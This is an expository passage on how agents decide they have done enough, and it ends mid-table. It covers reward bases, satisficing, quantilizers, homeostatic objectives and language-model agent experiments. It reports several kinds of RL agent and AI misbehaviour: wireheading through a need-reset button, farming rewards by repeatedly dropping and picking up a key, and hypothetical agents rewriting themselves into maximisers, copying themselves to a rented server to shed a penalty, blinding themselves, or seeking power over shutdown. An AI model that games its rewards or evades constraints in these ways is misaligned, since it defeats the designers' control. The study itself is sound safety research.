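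The simplest remedy is to let the agent observe its needs, so that it can store one value for the lever when it is hungry and another when it is full. Keramati and Gutkin's agents work this way. The drawback is that the agent has many more states to learn. A robot that distinguishes 100 places and ten levels of each of two needs has 10,000 states, and a simple table holds no useful value for any state the robot has not visited. A neural network can estimate values for unvisited states from similar ones, but it may estimate them badly.

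Planning is another remedy, since tree search uses the outcome's current value. It requires a model of the world and a new calculation for each decision, and every step of that calculation can add an error.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a cheaper method, in which the agent learns a separate value for each kind of reward. A *reward basis* is one such kind, for example food or water. Each has its own prediction error,

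δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

and when the agent has to choose, it adds the values together, weighting each by the current strength of the need, mᵢ:

V(s) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s)

Suppose a robot knows two rooms. The left one has a food value of 8 and a water value of 1, and the right one has a food value of 2 and a water value of 6. If both needs have a weight of 1, the left room scores 9 and the right room 8, so the robot goes left. After a large meal, the weight on food drops to 0. The scores become 1 and 6, and the robot goes right without learning anything new. If both weights are 0, both rooms score 0, and any penalty for moving is enough to keep the robot where it is.

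Millidge and colleagues use this to explain an experiment in which rats learned that one lever came with sweet juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then put the rats into a state resembling severe salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats approached the salt lever immediately. If they had relied on a single stored value for each lever, they would have avoided the salt lever until they had tasted the salt water again and found that they liked it.

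Some evidence suggests that the brain has separate signals for different kinds of reward. Millidge and colleagues re-analysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. The responses of seven neurons depended on the kind of reward as well as on how much the monkey liked it. Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the prediction errors for juice and banana. These results are preliminary because the sample is so small.

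The weighted sum treats the present need as if it would last. If a feeder gives 1 unit of food per step and γ = 0.9, its food value is 10, and a hungry robot will score the feeder at 10 even if three units would fill the robot. The robot will still stop in time, because the weight falls as it eats, but it may travel too far or give up too much to reach the feeder. The separate values also reflect the robot's past behavior, so they can mislead it when its needs change and it should take a new route.

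### A button that fills every need

All these remedies require the agent to do something useful to fill its needs. In November 2026, Metoyer tested what happens when it has a shortcut. The tests used two small grid worlds from MiniGrid, a standard collection of test environments. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. In both, the agent sees only a square of 7 by 7 cells, mostly in front of it. It earns up to 1 point for succeeding, with fewer points the longer it takes, and nothing for failing.

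Metoyer gave the agents three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts every episode at 0.5, grows a little at every step and stays between 0 and 1. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening a door reduces the corresponding need to 0. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agents could observe their needs and received the fall in drive as a reward in addition to the task reward.

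The shortcut used an action called "done", which normally does nothing in these worlds. For some agents, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. Taking this action at the start of an episode therefore gave the agent 0.75 points immediately. Researchers call this kind of interference with one's own reward *wireheading*.

All the agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each training run lasted 2 million steps and counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes near the end. In the table, "growth" is how much each need rises per step.

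| World and growth of needs | Advantage normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Giving agents an action that reset their needs cut the number of solved runs in DoorKey from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80, and in KeyCorridor from 20 of 20 to none. With slow growth and normalisation on, agents that could reset their needs did worse in DoorKey than agents that received only the task reward. They solved 1 of 20 runs, compared with 11 for agents with only the task reward and 20 for agents that had needs but could not reset them.

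The agents pressed the button on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the setting. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14 per cent. The rest of their behaviour was also close to random. In DoorKey they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and they usually wandered until time ran out. Their average drive was between 0.02 and 0.04, so their needs were almost completely full. Full needs did not make them rest because moving carried no penalty.

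### A failure of learning

Metoyer shows that the reward does not favour ignoring the task. Total relief in an episode cannot exceed the starting drive of 0.75, with or without the reset and however often the agent presses it. An episode that does not solve the task brings no other reward, so it is worth at most 0.75.

The agents would earn more reward by solving the task. A typical shortest route in DoorKey takes 17 steps, which earns 1 − 0.9 × 17/640 = 0.98 from the task reward alone, before discounting. Metoyer worked out the best routes for 200 layouts of each world, including one or two presses of the reset button where they helped. Every DoorKey layout had a solution worth at least 1.46 points with discounting, while the trained agents were getting about 0.7. The best plan is to press the button once or twice and then go to the goal.

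The agents had also found the goal in all but one of the 80 DoorKey runs with a reset, and in half of the runs they reached it within about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 runs that reached the goal and still ended in failure, only seven had partly learned the task before getting worse. In the other 70, the agent reached the goal by chance and never learned to return.

Metoyer suggests that the reset made random behaviour too rewarding. The nearly random agents already collected 93 to 96 per cent of the available relief. Each press brought relief immediately, while the goal turned up rarely, so the frequent small rewards may have outweighed the rare large one. Metoyer did not test this explanation. Another possible cause is the small bonus in PPO's settings for keeping the policy random. When needs are full and most actions lead to much the same return, even a small bonus could keep the agent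 wandering. Metoyer used only one size of bonus, so the experiments cannot separate these causes.

Charging for the reset solved the problem in DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.1 per press, an agent that pressed on one step in seven would lose about 1.4 discounted points over a full episode, almost twice what it could gain from the relief. With a penalty of 0.01, it would lose 0.14. Every run at 0.1 succeeded, although Metoyer had expected the agents to keep pressing and fail the task. Learning was slower than without a reset action, and agents in seven runs still pressed the button at least once per episode on average.

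### Farming and normalisation

Agents can also exploit their needs without a reset. Some of Metoyer's agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again because each pick-up relieved the need to grasp. This behavior, which Metoyer calls *farming*, became more common in DoorKey as needs grew faster. Out of 20 runs at each growth rate, none ended in farming at 1/160 per step, 4 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

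Farming does not produce a net gain in relief either. Agents that farmed at the fastest growth rate, 1/20, kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum, so their total relief was between −1.5 and −1.3 per episode. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all later stopped, and every run without a reset solved the task.

All the farming figures above come from runs with *advantage normalisation*, which rescales the advantages in each small batch of experience, much as GRPO rescales the scores within a group of answers. This makes a rare reward count for more when there is little else in the batch. Agents with only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs with normalisation and in none without it. Normalisation may also make the small gains from picking up a key count for more. At a growth of 1/40, 9 of 20 runs ended in farming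 with normalisation and none did without it. Turning it off did not help the agents that had a reset.

The runs without normalisation also give the best evidence that limiting reward is useful. When Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door opening, all 20 runs ended in farming, at about 297 pick-ups per episode, whereas none of 100 runs with needs that fill up did. A filled need therefore removed the gain from repetition, and these agents responded to that, although many of the agents with normalisation did not.

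### Needs and exploration

Metoyer found no sign that needs that grow back made agents solve DoorKey sooner. Agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step typically first solved the task after about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs did not grow back, and the difference was not statistically significant. The needs had helped mainly by rewarding the agent once for picking up the key and once for opening the door, two subgoals that Metoyer had chosen by hand.

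To remove that help, Metoyer kept only the need to see new views and compared it with an ordinary novelty bonus, which shrinks each time a view recurs within an episode. Agents with the novelty bonus solved the task in 17 of 20 runs. Agents with the need solved it in 11 runs when the need grew slowly and in none when it grew faster. Satiation gave these agents no advantage in exploring, and a designer who wants exploration would do better to reward it directly.

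### How far to trust the experiments

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments and reported all of them. Of 23 hypotheses, 9 failed. The failures included a formula meant to predict how tempting farming would be, the idea that farming takes hold before an agent has found the goal, and the expectation that farming would persist in KeyCorridor. Metoyer correctly predicted the collapse caused by the reset in both worlds, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The calculation that solving beats the 0.75 limit came after the experiments and assumes an agent that can see the whole grid. Part of the agents' difficulty could therefore come from their narrow view, though agents with the same view and no reset usually solved the task.

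Metoyer, the study's only author, used one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout, in two worlds that a person could solve in under a minute. Metoyer tested the penalty for pressing only in DoorKey. Because of a programming error, door openings did not change the agents' needs during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the world. Metoyer does not know how much this affected learning. Other algorithms, or PPO with a different bonus for randomness, might learn to press once and go to the goal.

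## Can an agent be built to accept good enough?

An agent with needs stops eating when another mouthful would leave it worse off. In the 1950s the decision researcher Herbert Simon described another way to stop. Someone looking for a flat sets a standard and takes the first flat that meets it, without checking whether there is a better one. Simon called this *satisficing* and the standard the *aspiration level*. The agents in Dubey and colleagues' simulations also had an aspiration level, but they only subtracted it from their rewards, whereas a satisficer uses it to decide whether to keep looking.

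### A rule for staying and switching

The simplest satisficing program tries options at random until one has an average reward above the level, and then keeps choosing the option with the highest average. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analysed a rule that also considers how often the agent has tried each option. This rule, *risk-sensitive satisficing*, gives every option a score, and the agent takes the option with the highest one:

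score = share of past tries × (average reward − aspiration level)

Suppose a robot has visited feeder A 20 times and found food on 8 visits, and has visited feeder B 5 times and found food on 3. The averages are 0.4 and 0.6, and the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. If the feeders go on paying at these rates, what the robot does depends on its level:

| Aspiration level | Score of A | Score of B | What the robot does |
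|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.08 | +0.02 | Goes to B and stays |
| 0.7 | −0.24 | −0.02 | Goes to B, then keeps switching |
| 0.3 | +0.08 | +0.06 | Stays at A |

At a level of 0.5, only B is good enough. Each visit to B raises its share and therefore its score, while A's score stays below zero, so the robot keeps choosing B.

With the threshold at 0.7, neither feeder is good enough. Using the number of visits instead of the share ranks the feeders the same way and makes the switching easier to follow. A then scores 20 × (−0.3) = −6 and B scores 5 × (−0.1) = −0.5. Each visit to B lowers its score by 0.1 on average, so after about 55 more visits B also reaches −6 and the robot tries A again. Each visit to A lowers its score by 0.3, three times as much, so the robot keeps making one visit in four to A, the worse feeder. It averages 0.55 points per visit instead of the 0.6 it would get from B alone.

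With the threshold at 0.3, both feeders are good enough, and the robot stays at the worse one because it has tried it more often. This is satisficing in Simon's sense, since the robot gets 0.2 fewer points per visit than it could and doesn't search for a better feeder.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if at least one option is truly above the level, the agent eventually chooses only such options. If it kept returning to an option below the level, that option's score, which scales with the number of visits, would fall without limit, so an option above the level would eventually have a higher score.

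Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's second theorem concerns *regret*, the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best option from the start. If an agent knows nothing about its options in advance, its regret grows forever, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries. Under risk-sensitive satisficing, regret stays below a fixed limit if the level lies halfway between the average rewards of the best and second-best options. The chance of a wrong choice then shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, so the expected number of wrong choices stays finite. For feeders with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and a level of 0.5, their formula gives a limit of about 25 visits to the worse feeder, a loss of about 5 points, however long the robot runs. They acknowledge that approximations in the proof might make the exact limit inaccurate, but their simulations agreed with it.

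To meet the condition, someone has to know roughly how good the two best options are, though not which ones they are. Only the best option is then above the level, so the agent accepts only the best. The theorem shows that a well-placed level helps an agent stop searching, but it doesn't cover an agent that settles for second best.

### When the level is out of reach

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, tested the same rule on agents choosing among eight options with random success rates between 0 and 1. They set the level at 1, which no option could exceed. The agents never stopped exploring, and regret grew linearly, as it would for the robot with a level of 0.7.

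They then let the agent lower its level as evidence came in. The new level is the best average so far plus a margin that shrinks as the agent becomes surer that the other options are worse. With feeders that average 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives a level of 0.76 after ten visits to the worse feeder and 0.604 after fifty. This produced less regret than a rival satisficing method. The level always stays slightly above the best average, so the agent is never satisfied by its own standard. It still comes close to settling, because the better feeder's shortfall shrinks towards zero while the worse feeder's stays near 0.2.

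Hyvärinen attributed insatiability to a standard that changes with experience. But in this experiment, a fixed standard kept the agent restless, and letting the standard change with experience largely stopped the restlessness.

Shinriki and colleagues also show what the rule implies about options the agent has abandoned. Adding the aspiration level to every score leaves the ranking unchanged and turns each score into an estimate:

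estimate = share × average reward + (1 − share) × aspiration level

As the agent neglects an option, that option's share falls and its estimate drifts back to the level. In one test, an agent with a level of 0.6 alternated for 100 steps between options that gave rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, then chose freely and took the better one. The formula puts the agent's estimate for the worse option at 0.4 at step 100 and 0.58 by step 1,000, although the agent had learned nothing new about it. The agent didn't go back to that option, because the estimate can't rise above 0.6 and the better option gave 0.8.

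### Settling for what is easy to learn

In larger worlds an agent may never finish looking for the best policy. *Satisficing Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Gummadi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of online shopping agents, which might have to go through thousands of offers to be sure of the best one. The paper's agent limits what it tries to learn. It keeps many guesses about the true values of its actions, and at each step it looks for a target action that balances the information needed to identify that action against the square of the value lost by taking it instead of the best one.

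For example, suppose one dock is worth 10 points and another is worth 9, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Finding out takes 1 bit of information. If the robot picks at random, it loses 1 point half the time, so its average squared loss is 0.5. A robot that tolerates an average squared loss of 0.5 can go to either dock without finding out which is worth more.

A setting called β (beta) controls the compromise. At zero the agent acts at random, and at very high values it searches for the best policy. Arumugam and colleagues tested this in a world with three rivers, where swimming up a stronger current led to a larger reward. With some values of β, the agent settled for an easier river and its smaller reward. With another value, it learned the best behaviour faster than an agent that aimed for it from the start. The right β differs between tasks, so a designer has to find it by trial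 and error.

This kind of satisficing limits an agent's search for better options, but the agent keeps working once it has settled. An agent that has settled for the easy river still swims up it in every episode.

### Aiming for a range

A designer can also limit the total that the agent tries to collect. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent that aims for an expected total within a chosen range, for example between 4 and 6 points. It needs a complete model of its world, and the world must not let it return to an earlier state. Before it starts, it works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from each state and after each action. In every state it then takes five steps:

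1. It finds the actions that can lead to totals above the middle of its range, and those that can lead to totals below it.
2. It picks one candidate freely from all its actions, and one more from each of these two groups.
3. It gives each candidate a range of its own, by shifting the current range until it fits what that action can achieve, and shrinking it if necessary.
4. It calculates probabilities for the candidates so that their ranges average out to lie within the current range, with the free candidate as likely as possible.
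5. It draws a candidate with those probabilities, carries it out and remembers that candidate's range.

When the agent sees which state it has reached, it converts the remembered range into one for that state and starts again.

Suppose the range is 4 to 6, the free candidate can only lead to totals of 7 to 10, and a second candidate can only lead to totals of 0 to 3. Step 3 gives them ranges of 7 to 9 and 1 to 3. If the agent takes each with a probability of one half, the ranges average 4 to 6, as required. But if nothing else is random, every run will end with 7 to 9 points or 1 to 3, and none with 4 to 6, because the algorithm guarantees only the average. Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent should prefer actions that keep the total predictable.

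The method also works with several quantities at once, such as the number of apples and oranges to buy and the price to pay. Since the agent isn't trying to maximise any of them, it often has many acceptable actions, and a designer can have it choose among them for safety. For example, it could favour actions that resemble a trusted policy, or avoid situations in which a malfunction could cause chaos. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these safety criteria too, because they want to avoid extreme optimisation.

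### A hundred paperclips

A designer might keep an ordinary maximiser and give it a goal it can complete, instead of changing how it chooses. Suppose an agent gets 1 point if it has made at least 100 paperclips and nothing otherwise. It has counted 100 and is 99 per cent sure the count is right.

The agent's expected score is 0.99. Suppose each recount lets it find and fix nine out of ten remaining mistakes. One recount raises the score to 0.999, and a second raises it to 0.9999. All the recounts together can add only 0.01 points, but each adds something, so the agent never stops if recounting carries no penalty. If each recount deducts 0.001 points, the agent does the first, which adds 0.009, and skips the second, which would add 0.0009. A bounded goal limits how much the agent can gain, but the agent stops only if effort lowers its score. In Metoyer's experiments, too, agents whose needs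 were fully met kept wandering because moving carried no penalty.

A threshold removes the attraction of certainty. The designer could tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, or any plan with an expected number of paperclips of at least 99. The table compares these rules with the original one:

| Plan | Chance of 100 clips | Expected number | Highest chance wins | At least 95% chance | At least 99 expected |
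|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 99% | about 100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recount once | 99.9% | about 100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turn a town into a guarded factory | 99.999% | 1 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gamble on a billion clips | 0.0001% | 1,000 | No | No | Yes |

Both thresholds let the agent stop, but neither makes it prefer stopping to taking over the town. With a threshold on the expected number, even a gamble that almost certainly produces nothing can be acceptable. The agent's behavior depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, which the threshold doesn't specify.

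### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

An agent built to accept good enough may still turn itself into a maximiser. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considers a satisficer, an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. If it can rewrite its own program, becoming a maximiser is an easy way to reach that level, because a maximiser with the same goal will do at least as well as a satisficer in any situation, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. When the task is complicated and the rewriting is simple, this may be the least troublesome plan. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably about as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a very reliable way to stop them from becoming maximisers.

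Commenters on the post objected that a satisficer has no need to rewrite itself if it can already reach its target, in which case Armstrong's argument shows only that rewriting is acceptable, not that the agent prefers it. But one commenter, BruceyB, gave an example in which rewriting is necessary. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can accept 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she turns herself into a maximiser.

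Sally has this problem because she decides one step at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance and keep to it, she could plan to refuse the first offer and remain a satisficer. The problem also disappears if clips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to her, since she then expects 8.5 either way. But she is then a maximiser with a bounded goal, and such an agent will keep recounting. A commenter suggested requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the level in future. Someone pointed out in reply that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the level, so that no bad news could lower its estimate.

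### Choosing at random among good outcomes

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a satisficer that doesn't rewrite itself and picks at random among acceptable outcomes also has a predictable tendency. In the paper's example, Pac-Man can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to him, in some order, and he picks at random among those worth at least 3.

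There are six ways to assign the values. In two of them death is worth 0, so he always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are both acceptable, so he survives half the time. Death is never more likely than survival, because there are two ways to survive and only one way to die.

Their theorem generalises this. Suppose one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, and we shuffle any utility function's values among the outcomes in every possible way. The versions that make the agent favour the larger set will outnumber those that make it favour the smaller set by at least n to one. This holds for maximisers, satisficers and every other decision rule that depends only on expected utility. An agent that stays active or gains resources can usually reach more outcomes than one that doesn't, and Turner and Tadepalli call this seeking power. The theorem matters for stopping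 because shutdown is often one outcome among many. If an agent can shut down in one way and carry on in 99, and all 100 outcomes are good enough, it will shut down one time in a hundred.

The theorem counts utility functions but doesn't show which ones designers will choose. Somebody who asks for 100 paperclips has not assigned values to outcomes at random. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that such results don't establish the general tendency towards power that arguments about catastrophe rely on. Turner and Tadepalli write that they have not proved that anyone will build such agents. The proof for satisficers also assumes that the agent chooses at random among acceptable outcomes, so it doesn't cover an agent that takes the acceptable plan with the fewest side effects.

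Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizers* in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as what human workers would do in its place, ranks them by expected return, and draws one at random from the top few per cent. Drawing from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so if workers would turn a town into a factory one time in a million, the quantilizer will do so at most one time in 100,000. It would also tend to stop counting when people do, though if one worker in a hundred recounts obsessively, the quantilizer might do so up to one time in ten.

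This protection comes entirely from the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers whose base distribution makes every outcome equally likely, because the top tenth of all possible outcomes could be mostly extreme. A quantilizer that imitates people is safer, but it can't do much better than the best of them.

### Several targets at once

In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas argues from biology that too much of something harms even the need it serves. He would give the agent several objectives, each with a set point, and penalise it for overshooting or falling short in proportion to the square of its distance from each one. The agent should then "do the deed and cool down", for example by making roughly 100 paperclips and staying idle until something drifts from its target. He also expects such an agent to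 accept new targets from people more readily, since it has little to gain by resisting them once it has met the current ones.

A numerical example shows how the scheme stops the recounting. Suppose the agent has equally weighted targets of 100 clips, a certain amount of electricity and no disturbance to its neighbours. It has used exactly its electricity target, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it is one clip short, so its expected penalty is 0.01. A recount reduces this to 0.001 but puts the agent 0.05 units over its electricity target, which adds a penalty of 0.0025, so the agent recounts once. A second recount would reduce the expected clip penalty by 0.0009 but add another 0.0075 for electricity, so the agent stops. A guarded factory that disturbed the neighbours by 5 units would add a penalty of 25 and reduce the expected clip penalty by at most 0.01.

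Pihlakas notes that an agent that balances its needs at every moment could spend all its time running between food and water. Pihlakas also notes that a target that is impossible to reach remains the furthest from being met and can absorb all the agent's effort, much like an aspiration level that no feeder can satisfy. The agent needs some way to give up on such a target.

A commenter on his post raises a more serious objection. The commenter describes an agent whose goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, with a small penalty for every thought and action. It won't build a fortress around the bin, because that takes too much work. But it could rent a server, copy its own program and remove the penalty from the copy. The copy would then keep working to make the 100 clips more secure, with almost no effort from the original. Giving the agent other objectives doesn't help, according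 to the commenter, because it can pursue them while the copy builds the fortress.

Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, and says that bounded objectives are necessary for safety but not sufficient. He disputes that the helper has no downside for the main agent, because the main agent is responsible for whatever its helper does, including any damage the fortress does to the main agent's other objectives. He also expects a properly built helper to have bounded objectives too. He doubts that anyone who orders 100 paperclips wants them guarded forever, since the customer will presumably collect them.

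His point about bounded objectives describes how helpers ought to be built, but gives the main agent no reason to build them that way. The point about penalties is stronger, but it depends on what the objectives measure. The laziness objective measures the agent's own effort, so the agent can avoid that penalty by letting a helper do the work. Disturbance to the neighbours is the same whoever causes it, so in the numerical example the agent would also lose 25 points for a helper's fortress, if it foresaw what the helper would do. If the designer had left the neighbours out of the objectives, the agent would lose no points for disturbing them.

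## Do language-model agents know when they have done enough?

Unlike the satisficers and homeostatic agents described so far, a language-model agent usually has no stopping rule that somebody could write down. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability at each step. One of the tokens is a marker that ends the text. To turn the model into an agent, a program carries out the commands the model writes, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another command, or when the program reaches a limit on rounds, time or money.

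An agent can stop without making any judgement about its task. A model with a 10 per cent chance of writing a final answer after each round, whatever had happened, would run for ten rounds on average. To know when it has done enough, an agent must be unlikely to stop while useful work remains and likely to stop once the work is finished.

### What training rewards

Suppose an agent's first answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and each check halves the chance of an error. The table shows the agent's expected score under three kinds of reward.

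| Checks | Chance of a right answer | 1 point if right | 1 point if right, minus 0.03 per check | 1 point if right within two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 0.975 | 0.885 | 0 |

If only success counts, another check always helps, as another recount did for the agent with 100 paperclips. With the penalty, two checks are best. The budget also leads to two checks here, but an agent with a budget never gains by stopping before the limit.

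A length penalty can also teach an agent to give up on hard questions, just as the robot that lost a point per step scored higher by leaving the flat than by cleaning it. A designer can prevent this by applying the penalty only to correct answers.

Under GRPO, the size of a length penalty can have no effect. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, minus 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens, and a model answers a question correctly eight times, using 1,000 tokens in four answers and 2,000 in the other four. The scores are 0.99 and 0.98. GRPO subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. A penalty ten times as large would give the same advantages, but with no penalty they would all be zero. On questions the model always gets right, even a tiny penalty therefore pushes it towards short answers as strongly as a large one would.

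### Letting models decide

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. In every round, the model could draft a new version, test it in conversations and adopt it, or declare that it was finished. Runs normally had a limit of 20 rounds. Each model had nine runs: three with no assigned goal, three with the goal of making itself happier, and three with the goal of making itself better.

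| Model | Runs it declared finished | Drafts it rejected | Test conversations per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 2.8 |

Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, and the model still did not declare itself finished. Its prompts stayed between 200 and 300 words long, but in a typical round about 30 per cent of the distinct words were new. One round's output described a "remarkable evolution", although it kept the same eight sections and swapped labels and adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced".

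The two Claude models ran the most tests, rejected the most drafts and always finished. Testing may have shown them that little was left to fix, but a model with a general tendency to leave things alone would also reject many drafts and stop early. Gemini-3 Pro rejected nearly half of its drafts yet rarely finished. The experiment also had no external goal to show when a prompt was good enough, so the models that stopped after two rounds may have stopped too soon.

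The wording of the task also affected how often models finished. They finished 15 of 18 runs when given no goal, 9 of 18 when told to become happier, and 7 of 18 when told to become better. The instructions without a goal said that finishing immediately was acceptable, which probably explains part of the difference. Grok-4 finished all six of its runs under the first two instructions but none of its three when told to become better. Those three runs continued for 18 or 19 rounds, until the text grew too long for the system.

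### Overshooting a target

Pihlakas, who argued for giving agents bounded objectives, has also tested whether language models keep to them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) put Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in four text-only simulations. In the first, the model had to keep one need near its target while random changes pushed the level up and down. The second had two independent needs of this kind. In the third, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two totals, each of which gave less reward per unit as it grew. In the fourth, the model harvested a crop that grew back faster if the model left more of it standing.

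Each model had ten runs of 100 steps in each simulation. It answered with one or two numbers per step and could see all its earlier actions and their results. The program reported the reward for each objective separately and never added them up, so the model could always see which objective was doing badly.

Both models usually managed a single need. With two needs, they often did well for a while and then pushed one level far past its target. The model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed, but at every step where a level was more than 10 units from its target, it lost 10 points for each unit of that distance. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for the first few steps. By step 99 it was adding 325 units to a level already more than 10,000 above its target. At that step it earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

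Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates, because they wanted to illustrate the kinds of failure, not rank the models. Some runs went well to the end. Both models date from 2024, and developers have released much more capable ones since, so the results are weak evidence about the agents people use in late 2026.

### A drive to maximise or a repeated pattern?

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, offer several explanations. One is that models default to the usual assumption in reinforcement learning that more reward is always better. Another is *self-imitation drift*, in which a model continues the pattern of its own recent actions and gives less and less weight to its instructions.

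The logged runs fit self-imitation better than they fit maximising reward or consumption. A model that maximised its total reward would have stopped adding to the overfull level, which was losing it 110,000 points per step. A model that maximised only consumption could have requested a million units at once, because the simulation set no upper limit. Instead, the model's last large requests were 310, 315, 320 and 325, which continued a series that had been rising by fives since step 31.

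Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved similarly with the two totals. They started at 110 and 120, so favouring the smaller one made sense. From step 4 the model divided its 10 units as 5 and 5, then 6 and 4, 7 and 3, and 8 and 2. By then the totals were 149 and 151, and it should have gone back to an even split. Instead it moved to 9 and 1, and from step 11 it put all 10 units into the same total for the remaining 90 steps. Under the simulation's formula, the 10 units from the last step earned 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 in the neglected total. The imbalance lost the model another 460 points on that step alone.

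Repetition can also make a model take too little. GPT-4o mini repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and then 4 units of the crop, and was still following this cycle at step 100, with the crop at its maximum of 20. By the regrowth formula, it could have taken 5 units at every step and the crop would have returned to 20 each time. A habit of copying earlier actions would produce this behaviour, but a drive to maximise would not.

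Self-imitation doesn't explain what starts the drift, or why GPT-4o mini overfilled a need in one run with amounts that varied in no obvious pattern. It also doesn't explain why the models rarely failed when they looked after a single need, since they had just as much history to copy. Another version of *BioBlue* favours the self-imitation explanation but calls the difference between single and multiple needs an open question. An experimenter could test the explanation by replacing the model's recorded actions with balanced ones after a run goes wrong. If the model was copying itself, it should recover.

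Pihlakas and colleagues also suspect that developers add up the rewards for different objectives without making each extra unit count for less. If 10 units earn 10 points however the model divides them between two objectives, the model loses nothing by ignoring one. If each objective instead earns the square root of the units it receives, an even split earns 2 × √5 ≈ 4.5 points and a one-sided split earns √10 ≈ 3.2. Simply adding the rewards could explain why a newly trained model neglects an objective, but not why a model would balance its objectives for 40 steps and then stop doing so.

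### Working past the goal

*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on tuning physics simulations. A finer grid usually makes a simulation more accurate but takes more computation. The models had up to ten attempts and could choose to stop after any of them. After each attempt, they were shown whether the result was accurate enough and how much computation they had used in total. Their instructions were to meet the accuracy requirement first and to keep the total computation low.

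One model met the requirement for a simulated fluid at its first attempt, and then made five more:

| Grid resolution | Error | Accurate enough? | Total computation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | Yes | 2.7 million |
| 40 | 0.21 | Yes | 22 million |
| 80 | 0.14 | Yes | 114 million |
| 160 | 0.19 | Yes | 703 million |
| 320 | 0.26 | Yes | 5.1 billion |
| 640 | Infinite | No | 40.6 billion |

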